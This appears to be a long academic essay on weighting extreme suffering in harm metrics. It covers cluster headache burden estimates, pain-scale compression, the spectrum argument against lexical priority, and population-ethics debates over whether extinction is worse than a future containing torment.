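Cluster headache shows how much the choice of metric can matter. It causes attacks of severe pain behind one eye, usually lasting 15 minutes to three hours, and patients can have several a day for weeks. In *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain from cluster headaches*, Parra (2024) estimates that it affects about three million adults a year. He simulated 3,036 patients, drawing the frequency, length and intensity of their attacks from published studies, and scaled the results to the world population.

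| Measure | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Time in pain of any intensity | 74,200 person-years |
| Time at 7 out of 10 or above | 46,200 person-years |
| Time at 9 out of 10 or above | 13,600 person-years, or almost 5 million days |

The headache specialist Mario Peres has suggested adding cluster headache to the Global Burden of Disease study with a disability weight of 0.7, according to *Most painful condition known to mankind*. At that weight, Parra's 74,200 person-years would come to about 52,000 DALYs. Migraine accounts for 43 million DALYs, because it affects more than a billion people.

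The burden is also very uneven. Parra estimates that the average untreated patient with the chronic form spends 596 hours a year in pain, compared with 99 hours for a treated patient with the more common episodic form. *Cluster Headache Frequency Follows a Long-Tail Distribution* (2019) uses a patient survey to argue that a small group has a large share of all attacks, so helping the typical patient could miss much of the suffering.

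Parra has since lowered his estimate of extreme suffering to about 3 million days a year. Using the Welfare Footprint grades, he estimated between 700,000 and 2 million days of Excruciating pain, and between 11 million and 33 million when he added Disabling pain. The highest figure is 47 times the lowest, although all describe the same disease. Much of the uncertainty is about how often attacks reach the top of the scale, and there is little data on this.

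### Evidence that pain scales compress the top

On an ordinary 0 to 10 scale, the worst pain looks at most ten times as bad as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that it is at least 100 times as intense, and that such experiences are common enough to matter for policy. If so, the last few points of the scale cover a huge range of pain.

They tested this with an online survey in 2019. After removing likely bots, they had 97 respondents, who recalled the worst and second-worst pains of their lives. Respondents rated both pains on a slider from 0 to 10, then wrote down how many times worse the worst one had been. Among the 77 people whose answers were clear, the median answer was twice as bad. The slider scores were much closer together, with medians of 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second-worst. Of the respondents whose two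 sets of answers could be compared, 86% wrote down a larger ratio than their slider scores implied.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that the range from the mildest pain to the worst must contain at least seven steps like the one between a person's second-worst pain and their worst. If each step doubles the intensity, the worst pain is at least 128 times as intense as the mildest. They also simulated people recalling experiences whose intensity followed either a normal or a lognormal distribution. The lognormal distribution, in which a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, better matched people's actual answers about pleasure.

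The evidence is suggestive but weak. A large gap between someone's two worst pains does not show that the gaps further down are equally large, so the doublings may not continue. People may also write "twice as bad" when they mean "a lot worse". Of the 77 respondents with clear answers about pain, 12 scored their second-worst pain higher than their worst, which shows that many had trouble with the task. The sample was also small, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge when they call for a larger survey.

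Some designers of pain scales intended each point to add more intensity than the one before. A scale for cluster headache comes with the instruction that a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If every point multiplies intensity by the same factor, that factor is about 1.6, and level 10 is 63 times as intense as level 1. This is well above the 10 times that a linear scale would give, but below the 100 that the hypothesis requires. The instruction is also one designer's judgement, not a measurement.

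There is also some evidence that people use rating scales linearly. In a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, 56% of participants reported using a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale this way. Evolution gives another reason for doubt, because if intense feelings use energy, natural selection should have made pain only as strong as changing behaviour requires. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that several causes of pain can occur together, so a system tuned for ordinary injuries may still be able to produce extreme pain on rare occasions. They suggest that the evidence for and against linear scales may apply to different parts of the scale, with ratings being roughly linear up to about 8 and then covering a much wider range of pain near the top.

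The hypothesis is about how reported scores relate to true intensity, so even if it is true, it does not show that intense suffering deserves extra moral weight. A classical utilitarian who learned that level 10 is 1,000 times as intense as level 1 would count it as 1,000 times as bad, while still giving every unit of true intensity the same weight. The hypothesis supports a curved f for reported scores, and a harm metric has only reported scores as input. It does not settle the moral question of whether f should also curve for true intensity.

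### What sufferers and the public report

Testimony is the most direct evidence about the worst pain. One patient quoted by Parra describes being "literally plunged into the pain, like in a swimming pool". According to *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a clinical guideline, cluster headache drives 55% of patients to consider suicide. Mental suffering can be as bad. Parra quotes a person with cancer in their bones who found the psychological pain of their earlier depression worse.

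When one person rates several painful conditions, the comparison doesn't depend on different people using the scale in the same way. In a survey of 1,604 cluster headache patients, led by the neurologist Mark Burish, the average rating for cluster headache was 9.7 out of 10. Patients who had also experienced the other conditions rated labour pain 7.2, gunshot wounds 6.0 and migraine 5.4 on average. Of the 663 who also had migraine, 506 gave cluster headache the maximum score, and none of those 506 gave migraine the maximum. This is good evidence that cluster headache is worse, but it doesn't establish how many times worse, because nobody could score it above 10.

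Ratings from memory also tend to describe the worst attacks. When patients in one Danish study kept a diary, the median score was about 7. In an Italian study of untreated attacks that patients considered typical, 69% scored 9 or more. This difference affects metrics of extreme suffering, since a count of attacks scored 9 or more excludes those scored 7.

When researchers ask the public to choose between patients, the answers often favour severe conditions more strongly than ratings would suggest. Parra describes an American study from 1996 in which people rated several conditions and then decided how many cures of a milder one would be as good as one cure of appendicitis. Their ratings implied 10 cures of chronic headache or 17 of a damaged knee, but when asked directly they answered 800 and 12,000. Since untreated appendicitis kills, much of the gap may reflect the extra weight people give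 to saving lives. Even so, the study shows that treating a cure's value as proportional to the improvement in rating can badly misrepresent what people would choose.

### Lexical priority and the spectrum argument

Even if the weight given to suffering rises faster than its intensity, enough mild pain can still outweigh agony. Some philosophers reject such trade-offs. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), Jamie Mayerfeld argues that no amount of lifelong bliss for others could justify allowing one person's lifelong torture. Magnus Vinding holds that preventing extreme suffering should take priority over everything else. He reasons that people in such a state find it unbearable, and that benefits to others do not make it bearable for them.

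A metric with lexical priority ranks outcomes by their total suffering above some threshold and uses the total of lesser suffering only to break ties. If cluster headache crossed the threshold and migraine never did, cluster headache would take priority however many people had migraine.

The main objection is the spectrum argument, which Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed in the 1990s. It goes like this:

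1. One person suffers torture at level 10 for a year.
2. In a second outcome, a million people suffer at level 9.9 for a year. This seems worse, because the pain is almost as bad and a million times as many people feel it.
3. In a third outcome, a million times as many people again suffer at level 9.8, which seems worse still.
4. After 90 such steps, an unimaginably large number of people have a mild headache at level 1.
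5. If each outcome is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, the headaches are worse than the torture.

Transitivity means that if Z is worse than Y, and Y is worse than X, then Z is worse than X. Anyone who believes that no number of headaches is worse than torture must therefore reject one of the steps or give up transitivity.

One can refuse a step by accepting a sharp threshold. Perhaps pain becomes unbearable at a certain level, and unbearable pain differs in kind from milder pain. The Welfare Footprint definition of Excruciating pain is somewhat like this, since it describes pain that animals and people normally can't tolerate even briefly. But if the threshold is at 9, one person in pain at 9.0 for a minute is worse than a billion people in pain at 8.9 for their whole lives. That is hard to believe, because the two pains feel almost identical and no survey could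 reliably distinguish them.

Simon Knutsson has explored a reply based on vagueness. Removing one grain of sand doesn't turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, in a logic where statements can be partly true, each claim that a slightly milder pain for many more people is worse could be almost completely true, while the conclusion about headaches is false. Someone could then reject that conclusion without believing in a precise cutoff. This is less helpful to someone designing a metric, who must still choose a cutoff and treat 8.9 and 9.0 differently.

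Another way to reject a step is to limit how bad any number of pains at a given level can be in total, with higher limits for worse pains. No number of headaches could then be as bad as torture, and the limits could still fall gradually from each level to the next. The drawback is that additional victims matter less and less. Once enough people are suffering at some level, another million would add almost nothing to the total, although each of them would suffer just as much as the first.

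Rachels and Temkin themselves used arguments of this kind to cast doubt on transitivity, the principle that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. Rejecting transitivity preserves every intuition about the individual steps, as well as the belief about torture. But a ranking can then go in a circle, where each outcome from the torture to the headaches is worse than the one before it, yet the torture is worse than the headaches. Someone who paid a little for each improvement could end up paying forever. No harm metric could represent such a ranking, because numerical scores are always transitive.

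Alastair Norcross instead accepts the conclusion that enough headaches could outweigh something terrible. He points out that most of us tolerate speed limits high enough to cause some deaths, because slower traffic would inconvenience millions of people. He thinks the belief that headaches could never add up to that much is unreliable, because nobody can imagine numbers as large as those in the argument.

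Risk raises a further problem for lexical priority. Driving to a restaurant carries a tiny chance of being trapped in a burning car. If avoiding extreme suffering took absolute priority, no meal could justify the trip. Defenders can answer that people accept such risks only because they fail to imagine the pain, and that someone in the burning car would judge the trip differently. This is probably true, but it is unclear why the judgement made in agony should be the only one that counts. In practice, lesser harms would almost never affect a planner's decisions under lexical priority, because nearly every policy slightly changes the chance that someone will suffer terribly.

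### When outcome B overtakes outcome C

Whether outcome B is worse than outcome C depends on the curve. B is worse only if a year of the captives' distress counts more than ten times as much as a year of moderate depression. Suppose, only to make the calculation possible, that the captives are at level 8 and the people with depression are at level 5.

Let S be the number of times worse level 10 is than level 1, and let every point on the scale multiply the badness by the same factor. If level 10 has a weight of 1, the weight of level x is

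f(x) = S^((x − 10)/9)

The levels in B and C are three points apart, so the ratio of their totals is

B/C = (1/10) × S^(3/9)

This equals 1 when S is 1,000. The table gives the totals in person-years, after weighting:

| Form of f | Weight at level 8 | Weight at level 5 | Total for B | Total for C | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8 | 0.5 | 800,000 | 5,000,000 | C |
| Exponential, S = 100 | 0.359 | 0.077 | 359,000 | 774,000 | C |
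| Exponential, S = 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.022 | 215,000 | 215,000 | Equal |
| Exponential, S = 10,000 | 0.129 | 0.006 | 129,000 | 60,000 | B |
| Lexical, threshold at 7 | Above | Below | 1,000,000 above the threshold | 0 above the threshold | B |
| Lexical, threshold at 9 | Below | Below | 0 above the threshold | 0 above the threshold | C, if a linear total breaks the tie |

Current evidence is not enough to show which row is right. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue for an S of at least 100. Parra reports that they privately gave a central estimate of about 10,000 and a range from 100 to 100 million. The order of B and C reverses at an S of 1,000, well inside that range.

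The flip point also moves a great deal if the assumed levels change. For a gap of d points, it is at S = 10^(9/d):

| Gap between B and C | S at which B overtakes C |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 32,000 |
| 3 points | 1,000 |
| 4 points | About 180 |
| 5 points | About 63 |

A one-point error in rating either group is easy to make and can matter as much as a thirtyfold error in S.

An exponential curve may also be the wrong shape. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that scores are roughly linear up to 8 and that only the steps above 8 stand for larger increases in suffering. If so, a year at level 8 is 1.6 times as bad as a year at level 5, and C remains far worse. They recommend testing whether a result still holds if the step from 8 to 10 is as large as the step from 0 to 8. C is still far worse under that assumption, because even captives who spent all ten years at level 10 would suffer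 only 3.2 times as much per year as people at level 5.

With lexical priority, the result depends on where the threshold is and how much people's suffering varies. If the threshold is at 7, B is worse only if the people in C spend less than a tenth of the year above it. People with moderate depression can average 5 and still have days above 7.

Even with linear weights for intensity, B could overtake C if harm grew faster than in proportion to duration. Parra notes that people with cluster headache often cope because they have breaks between attacks, so unbroken suffering may be worse than its length suggests. B would overtake C if the harm to each person grew with roughly the 1.8th power of duration, which would make ten years of suffering about 63 times as bad as one.

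### Choosing a curve without good measurements

The practical objection to extra weight is that the result then depends on a curve nobody has measured. In Parra's comparison, people spend about 1,300 times as much time in migraine attacks as in cluster headache attacks. He found that cluster headache would be the larger burden only if each extra point of pain counted about six times as much as the last. Pain at level 7 would then have a weight of 0.005, compared with 1 at level 10, and level 10 would be about ten million times as bad as level 1, far beyond the central estimate of 10,000. When Parra ignored all pain below 7, a factor of a little under two per point was enough. Someone who wanted either disease to rank first could find a defensible curve that produced that ranking.

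Leaving the choice of weighting curve open would be dangerous in a law or a company framework. A developer could choose a flat curve, which gives intense suffering little extra weight, to keep a harm below its severity threshold, and a campaigner could choose a steep one to push it above. Counting deaths or dollars leaves no comparable choice once someone has set the thresholds.

But a linear curve is also a choice, and the evidence for it is no better. It treats one person at level 10 as being as bad as ten people at level 1, which almost nobody believes. Leaving out intensity altogether, as the British risk register's casualty count does, requires an even stronger assumption. Any metric implies a curve, even if its designers don't write one down.

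Better measurements are possible. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest finer scales, with vivid descriptions of the points along them. They also suggest surveys that ask how many fairly pleasant days people would swap for bland ones to gain one more day as good as their best. Researchers could ask similar questions about mild and extreme suffering. Parra would give priority to respondents who are going through extreme suffering or have long experience of it, since others may not know what they are rating. Health economists already run similar interviews, but the results have depended heavily on how the questions are worded.

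Until such data exist, evaluators can report the time spent in each grade of suffering and the curve at which any ranking flips. Reporting that C is worse than B unless S exceeds 1,000 is more informative than giving either total alone. Many decisions don't require a curve. A company that included years of severe suffering in its severity threshold would need one only when choosing between preventing a smaller amount of severe suffering and a much larger amount of moderate suffering.

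## How population ethics ranks extinction against a future with suffering

Scales of catastrophe usually put human extinction at the top, as Saeri and colleagues' scale and Anthropic's policy do. This is a moral judgement, though few people would object to it, because it treats a world with nobody in it as worse than one where people survive and some suffer terribly. Moral theories disagree about that comparison.

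The disagreement belongs to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Extinction involves two losses. Everyone alive loses the rest of their life, and the people who would have come later never exist. *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014) discusses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover that isolates the second loss. Everyone takes a drug that makes them infertile but so happy that they don't mind. Nobody dies early, but no one else is ever born. Glover thought that taking the drug would still be wrong.

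### Ten billion people or none

Suppose that without the drug, the next generation would be ten billion people. On a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living the life, 99% of them would have lives at +5 and 1% at −100. With the drug, there would be no next generation, so its total wellbeing would be zero.

The total view, which is how classical utilitarians compare populations, ranks them by the sum of everyone's welfare. For the surviving world, in billions of points, that is

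9.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = 49.5 − 10 = +39.5

so survival is much better than extinction. If suffering counts k times as much as happiness, as in the earlier formula for welfare, the sum becomes 49.5 − 10k. It reaches zero at k = 4.95, and above that extinction ranks higher.

The flip point depends heavily on how many people are in torment. If a share p of the population is at −100 and everyone else is at +5, it is

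k = 5 × (1 − p) / (100 × p)

| Share of people at −100 | Weight on suffering above which extinction ranks higher |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 50 |
| 1% | 4.95 |
| 2% | 2.45 |
| 4.8% | About 1 |

On the total view, extinction is better than a future with 5% of people in torment, even though this view gives suffering no extra weight. Classical utilitarians therefore have reason to put extinction at the top of a scale of harm only if they expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering.

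Critical-level views can reverse the ranking without giving suffering any extra weight. On these views, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level c, so each new life counts as its welfare minus c. The surviving world scores 39.5 − 10c, and extinction ranks higher if c is above 3.95. The 9.9 billion people at +5 are glad to be alive, but each then adds less than 1.05 points, which is too little to make up for the people in torment.

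The average view cannot rank extinction without an extra rule, because an empty world has no average welfare to compare with the surviving world's +3.95.

Many people hold another view, the procreation asymmetry. Frick defines it as the belief that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. If we apply this view to the example in the simplest way, the 9.9 billion happy people add nothing and the 100 million miserable ones subtract ten billion points. Extinction therefore ranks higher, and it would even if only one person were miserable.

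Pure negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts, gives the same result here for a different reason. Someone who accepts the asymmetry cares about the happiness of people who already exist, whereas a pure negative utilitarian gives weight to anyone's happiness only where it reduces suffering.

### When people alive today die

This difference matters when extinction comes from a pandemic or a hostile AI system. Suppose ten billion people are alive now, with the same mix of welfare, and each has half their life left. Their remaining years contain 24.75 billion points of happiness and five billion of suffering. The table shows what extinction would remove, in billions of points.

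| View | Rest of present people's lives | Each future generation | Higher-ranked outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +19.75 | +39.5 | Survival |
| Suffering counts six times | −5.25 | −10.5 | Extinction |
| Critical level of 4.5 | +19.75 | −5.5 | Survival, if at most three generations would follow |
| Procreation asymmetry | +19.75 | −10 | Survival, if only one generation would follow |
| Negative utilitarianism | −5 | −10 | Extinction |

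On the critical-level view and the asymmetry, the deaths of present people are a grave loss, enough to make extinction worse than a short future with suffering. But that loss happens only once, while each new generation adds more misery, so the deaths hardly affect the comparison if humanity has many generations ahead.

These sums measure only how good the outcomes are. Most people believe that killing someone wrongs them even if the world would be better afterwards. A person can therefore think an empty future is better than the one in the example and still think that killing people to bring it about would be monstrous.

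Present people also have an interest in humanity continuing after them. Frick cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that cancer research, social reform and many traditions would lose much of their point if people knew that nobody would come after them. Frick thinks this interest fades after a few generations, so it can't explain why anyone should care about extinction thousands of years from now.

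### The case for an asymmetry

Modern negative utilitarianism goes back to a few remarks by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Toby Ord quotes the main passage in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). Popper thought that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, while nothing similar calls on us to make people happier when they are already doing well. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. He therefore proposed that policy should aim to minimize avoidable suffering for all, alongside the principles of tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

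Popper's remark about different people bears most directly on extinction. A person who accepts a painful operation for the sake of later pleasures is compensated for the pain. In the example, the 100 million people in torment get no such compensation, because the happiness belongs to the other 9.9 billion.

Popper was writing about people who exist. In 1967 Jan Narveson extended the idea to people who might exist, and he later summed it up in the slogan that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Jeff McMahan gave the asymmetry its name in 1981. Its appeal is easiest to see when a couple are deciding whether to have a child. Knowing that the child would live in agony seems a decisive reason against having it, but hardly anyone thinks that a couple who don't want children do wrong by not having a child they know would be happy.

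Public policy also mostly follows this intuition. The philosopher John Broome, whom Frick quotes, points out that when officials put a value on road safety, they count the people saved but ignore all the descendants those people will have. Harm metrics for AI do the same. A death toll cannot exceed the number of people alive, so a metric that counts only deaths, injuries and money gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. To rank extinction as far worse than the death of nearly everyone, a metric would also have to give weight to those generations.

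The asymmetry is surprisingly hard to explain. Narveson suggested that we have duties only to people who actually exist at some time. A miserable child can therefore complain about being born, but no one exists to complain when a happy child is never born. Frick shows the problem with this view through a case in which someone must create either a person who suffers for 25 years or a different person who suffers for 50. Only the person they create counts, so whichever choice they make is wrong and the other would have been right. The view therefore gives them no basis for choosing the shorter suffering, which is the obvious answer.

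Derek Parfit's non-identity problem raises a further difficulty. A woman can have a moderately happy child now or, by waiting, a different child who will be very happy. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait. But if there is no reason to create happy people, the second child's extra happiness seems to give her no reason to wait, and the first child can't complain about a life worth living. The same problem affects decisions about the distant future, because large policy changes affect who meets whom and so who is born. A theory that gives no weight to the happiness of anyone whose existence depends on the decision could not rank a flourishing future above a mediocre one with different people in it.

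McMahan sharpened another objection. A life can be good for the person who lives it, in the sense that its good parts outweigh the bad, even though there would be nobody to be worse off if that person had never existed. If the badness of a miserable life is a reason not to create it, why is the goodness of a happy life no reason to create it?

Frick answers with an analogy to promises. People have a reason not to make promises they can't keep, but no reason to make promises just to keep them, because the reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it. Frick thinks that reasons to give people good lives are likewise conditional on those people existing. Creating a miserable person violates the requirement that anyone we create should have a life worth living, while creating a happy person or creating nobody satisfies it.

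Frick supports the comparison with an argument about why well-being matters:

1. People's well-being matters because people matter.
2. A person matters because of certain properties, such as being able to have reasons and choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So when a possible happy person never exists, there is nobody whose missing happiness is a moral concern.

Frick's argument depends mostly on its first step. Someone could agree that well-being matters for people's sake and still think it good that more people exist to enjoy it, much as a parent who loves a child for the child's own sake may be glad to have had the child. *Against Conditional Beneficence* makes the related objection that Frick equivocates between two meanings of "state-regarding" reasons, the kind he rejects. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also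 criticise his account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

Philosophers keep proposing other foundations for the procreation asymmetry, but the intuition is much more secure than any of the explanations for it. Tamras (2025), in *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, argues that a possible child's well-being creates no reasons by itself, but can strengthen or cancel other reasons for having the child. Aaron (2023) calls his own attempt *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*.

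Frick can accept the asymmetry without welcoming extinction. He argues that humanity has value in its own right, as a language or an animal species does, and that the proper response to such value is to preserve it. Someone who wants an endangered language to survive need not want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, Frick can object to extinction without claiming that a larger population is better. He accepts that the reason to preserve humanity would no longer hold if future lives became too bleak to be worth living. His argument does not settle how much misery a mostly happy world may contain before that reason no longer holds, so it leaves the example with 1% in torment unresolved.

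### The world-destruction objection

The best-known attack on negative utilitarianism is R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some further suffering is certain if humanity survives, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart considers such an act wicked. He adds that the theory would treat a painless murder as a benefit to the victim.

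Smart noticed that Popper's two other principles might forbid using the weapon, since destroying everyone would be intolerant. But he thought those principles had force only because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. According to Ord, Popper conceded that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were a test of right action, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

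Ord distinguishes four versions of the theory, which are open to different objections:

| Version | How happiness counts | Ord's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Not at all | It makes no difference whether a blissful world loses nearly all its joy |
| Lexical | Only to break ties | Preventing one pinprick would justify that loss |
| Lexical threshold | It can't outweigh suffering beyond some limit | Somewhere a tiny increase in suffering must matter infinitely |
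| Weak | Less than suffering | It has no clear common unit for the two |

The objection to weak versions applies to the example with ten billion people. To say that suffering counts five times as much as happiness, one needs to know when an amount of suffering equals an amount of happiness. If "equal" means equally important morally, the extra weight contradicts the definition. Ord thinks the only workable unit is how much each affects a person's own welfare.

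His main argument against every version of negative utilitarianism is that it can require preventing exchanges that would make everyone better off. Suppose everyone wants to accept five units of suffering for ten units of happiness, for example by training hard for a race they will enjoy. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, the exchange makes the world worse, and a negative utilitarian should prevent it.

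This is a strong objection to giving suffering extra weight within a single life, but it has less force against Popper's claim about different people. Someone could let individuals trade their own pain for their own pleasure at any rate they like, and still give suffering extra weight when one person suffers and another benefits. The choice between extinction and a future with 1% of people in torment involves this kind of trade-off between people. Such a view has its own awkward consequences, because most policies both affect each person's good and bad experiences and shift burdens between people.

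Negative utilitarians also dispute Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher has supported their view. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* names several academics who have described their views in similar terms, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of" a negative utilitarian.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that Smart's objection also applies to classical utilitarianism. He imagines that someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total happiness would be slightly greater. If humanity's total is +39.5 and the replacements' would be +39.6, a classical utilitarian has to approve of killing ten billion people, even if the world is already a paradise.

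Classical utilitarians can answer that nobody will ever be in a position to kill everyone to create more happiness, or that people willing to do so would do more harm than good. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians can say the same about killing to prevent suffering, since a failed attempt could leave more suffering behind, animals would still suffer if only humans died, and people with unusual values have strong reasons to cooperate with everyone else. He also thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness, since people accept something like the first when a vet puts down an injured animal, while the second has no such familiar counterpart.

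Knutsson seems right that the killing itself doesn't favour either classical or negative utilitarianism. Both theories judge acts only by their results, so both allow any act with good enough results, and adding a rule against killing would fix both. But such a rule wouldn't rule out using Glover's drug, which kills nobody. A negative utilitarian would still have to welcome the end of a paradise in which people occasionally prick their fingers, while a classical utilitarian would not. Knutsson mostly sets this question of value aside, though he believes that positive well-being doesn't exist and suspects that what people call pleasure is relief from discomfort. Anyone who has enjoyed a piece of music without feeling discomfort beforehand may find that hard to accept.

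### What the total view permits

Giving suffering no extra weight raises its own problem. On the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and some philosophers have come to accept it. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a worse version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also includes any number of people in torment.

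Suppose world A contains ten billion people at +90 points each, for a total of 900 billion. World B contains ten billion people at −100 each, for a total of −1,000 billion, plus a crowd of people at +1 each. If the crowd exceeds 1,900 billion people, B has the higher total. A classical utilitarian must then prefer B, where ten billion people are in torment, to A, where everybody flourishes, because B also contains a vast number of people who are only just glad to be alive.

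Arrhenius suggests that someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the worse version because they give more weight to suffering. A fixed multiplier isn't enough to support this position, however, because any finite weight only increases the size of the crowd needed to outweigh the suffering. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the people in torment lower B's total by 100,000 billion points, and a crowd of just over 100,900 billion makes up for it.

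Avoiding the conclusion altogether requires a more basic change. One option is to set the critical level above +1, so that adding the crowd makes the world worse. Another is to limit how much good barely happy lives can add up to. A third is to hold that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a set of plausible principles leads to this third view. One of them is that a huge number of slightly bad lives is not worse than a population of terrible ones. So the view that looked fanatical when Ord attacked it also follows from some fairly ordinary intuitions.

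### How people trade happiness against suffering

Most of these arguments rely on intuitions, usually those of philosophers. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied the public's intuitions through nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly Americans. In the first three experiments, participants stated what percentage of a population would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all.

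| Participants | Happiness and suffering described | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 474 | Extreme: falling in love, torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| 356, in four groups | Both extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| | Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| | Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| | Both mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| 278 | Both mild and exactly equal in intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

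The ratio of about three to one for extreme experiences does not establish the public's value of k, because participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. In that case, they could have given equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. To rule this out, Caviola and colleagues told participants in the last experiment that the people concerned would consider an hour of each experience, taken together, exactly neutral. Participants still wanted about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. Pairing the experiences this way comes close to the common unit that Ord asks for, and the result suggests that at least some people give suffering more weight.

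At that weight, survival still beats extinction in the example, by 49.5 to 16. It stays ahead even at a weight of three. The average also doesn't show that a large group of participants gave suffering no extra weight. In the last experiment, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%.

However, the participants don't seem to have added up welfare. The scale they saw in the second experiment put mild happiness at +1 and extreme suffering at −100. Adding up those numbers would have led them to require more than 99% of people to be happy, but they asked for only 82%. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, about 1% would have been enough, but they asked for 62%. They apparently gave more weight to the number of people than to the intensity of their feelings. A public that thinks this way may underestimate how bad a future would be if a small minority suffered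 extremely.

Participants gave almost the same answers whether the happiness and suffering belonged to one person or to different people. This makes it harder to answer Ord by treating the two cases differently.

Participants also rejected the procreation asymmetry. In a fourth experiment, 157 people judged how adding one person would change a world of a million people with neutral lives, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no change. Adding a very happy person scored 5.06 and adding a very unhappy one scored 3.08, so they judged the improvement to be about as large as the deterioration. The result was similar when 369 participants judged adding a person to a world that was either empty or held ten billion people. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in this finding because he expects the answers to depend on which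 other populations people can choose from.

Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between large civilisations that differed only in size. People preferred the smaller of two miserable civilisations much more strongly than they preferred the larger of two happy ones. When the choice was between one billion and ten billion happy people, they slightly preferred one billion. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes that the public's views support concentrating on preventing futures with huge numbers of miserable beings.

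That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Some participants worried about overcrowding although the instructions ruled it out, and in other experiments people judged that adding suffering people to a miserable world improved it if this raised the average. Participants paid more attention to totals when Caviola and colleagues encouraged them to reflect. Untrained intuitions about billions of people are a poor guide to the right weight, but they do show that neither classical nor negative utilitarians can claim that common sense supports their view.

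### Choosing when every theory fails somewhere

It would be convenient if some cleverer theory avoided all these problems. Arrhenius proved that none can, if it has to meet five conditions that each seem hard to deny:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Limited priority.** Giving some large number of people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can justify a slight loss for one person, however badly off.
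- **Non-elitism.** It can be worth making one well-off person slightly worse off in order to raise enough worse-off people to the same level.
- **Non-sadism.** There is some number of bad enough lives such that adding them is no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- **Quality.** There is some number of excellent lives that it is at least as good to add as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

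The proof combines many small comparisons, each of which follows from one of the conditions, to reach a contradiction. Every theory that ranks populations in a consistent order must therefore violate at least one condition. The total view violates quality, as the example with worlds A and B shows. Any view that multiplies suffering by a fixed number also violates quality. Critical-level views violate non-sadism. With a critical level of 4, adding 100 people at +3 counts as −100, which is worse than adding one person at −10, which counts as −14. Absolute negative utilitarianism violates dominance, since it ranks two worlds without suffering as equally good no matter how much happier one of them is.

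The proof assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Someone who gives lexical priority to preventing agony can avoid the proof's conclusion by denying this and accepting a sharp break somewhere between agony and milder pain. Frick avoids it by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available. Both approaches require giving up something that most people would have taken for granted.

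Moral uncertainty is the problem of how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. One proposal is to weight the value each theory gives an outcome by how likely the theory is to be right. In the example without any deaths, survival is worth +39.5 on the total view and −10 on the simple version of the asymmetry. Someone considering only these two theories would choose survival if they gave the total view more than about a 20% chance of being right, because 0.2 × 39.5 is roughly 0.8 × 10. The method tends to favour the theory on which the most is at stake, and a theory on which some suffering is infinitely bad would override all the others even at a tiny probability. It also assumes that a point means the same in each theory, which is doubtful when theories differ about what has value.

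A more modest approach is to look for choices on which the theories agree. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* that every theory might recommend the same climate policy, despite the impossibility results. This approach can't rank extinction against survival with misery. But according to every view in the table of verdicts, it is better to reduce the share of people in torment from 1% to 0.1%, and to prevent a disaster that would kill billions and leave the survivors in misery.

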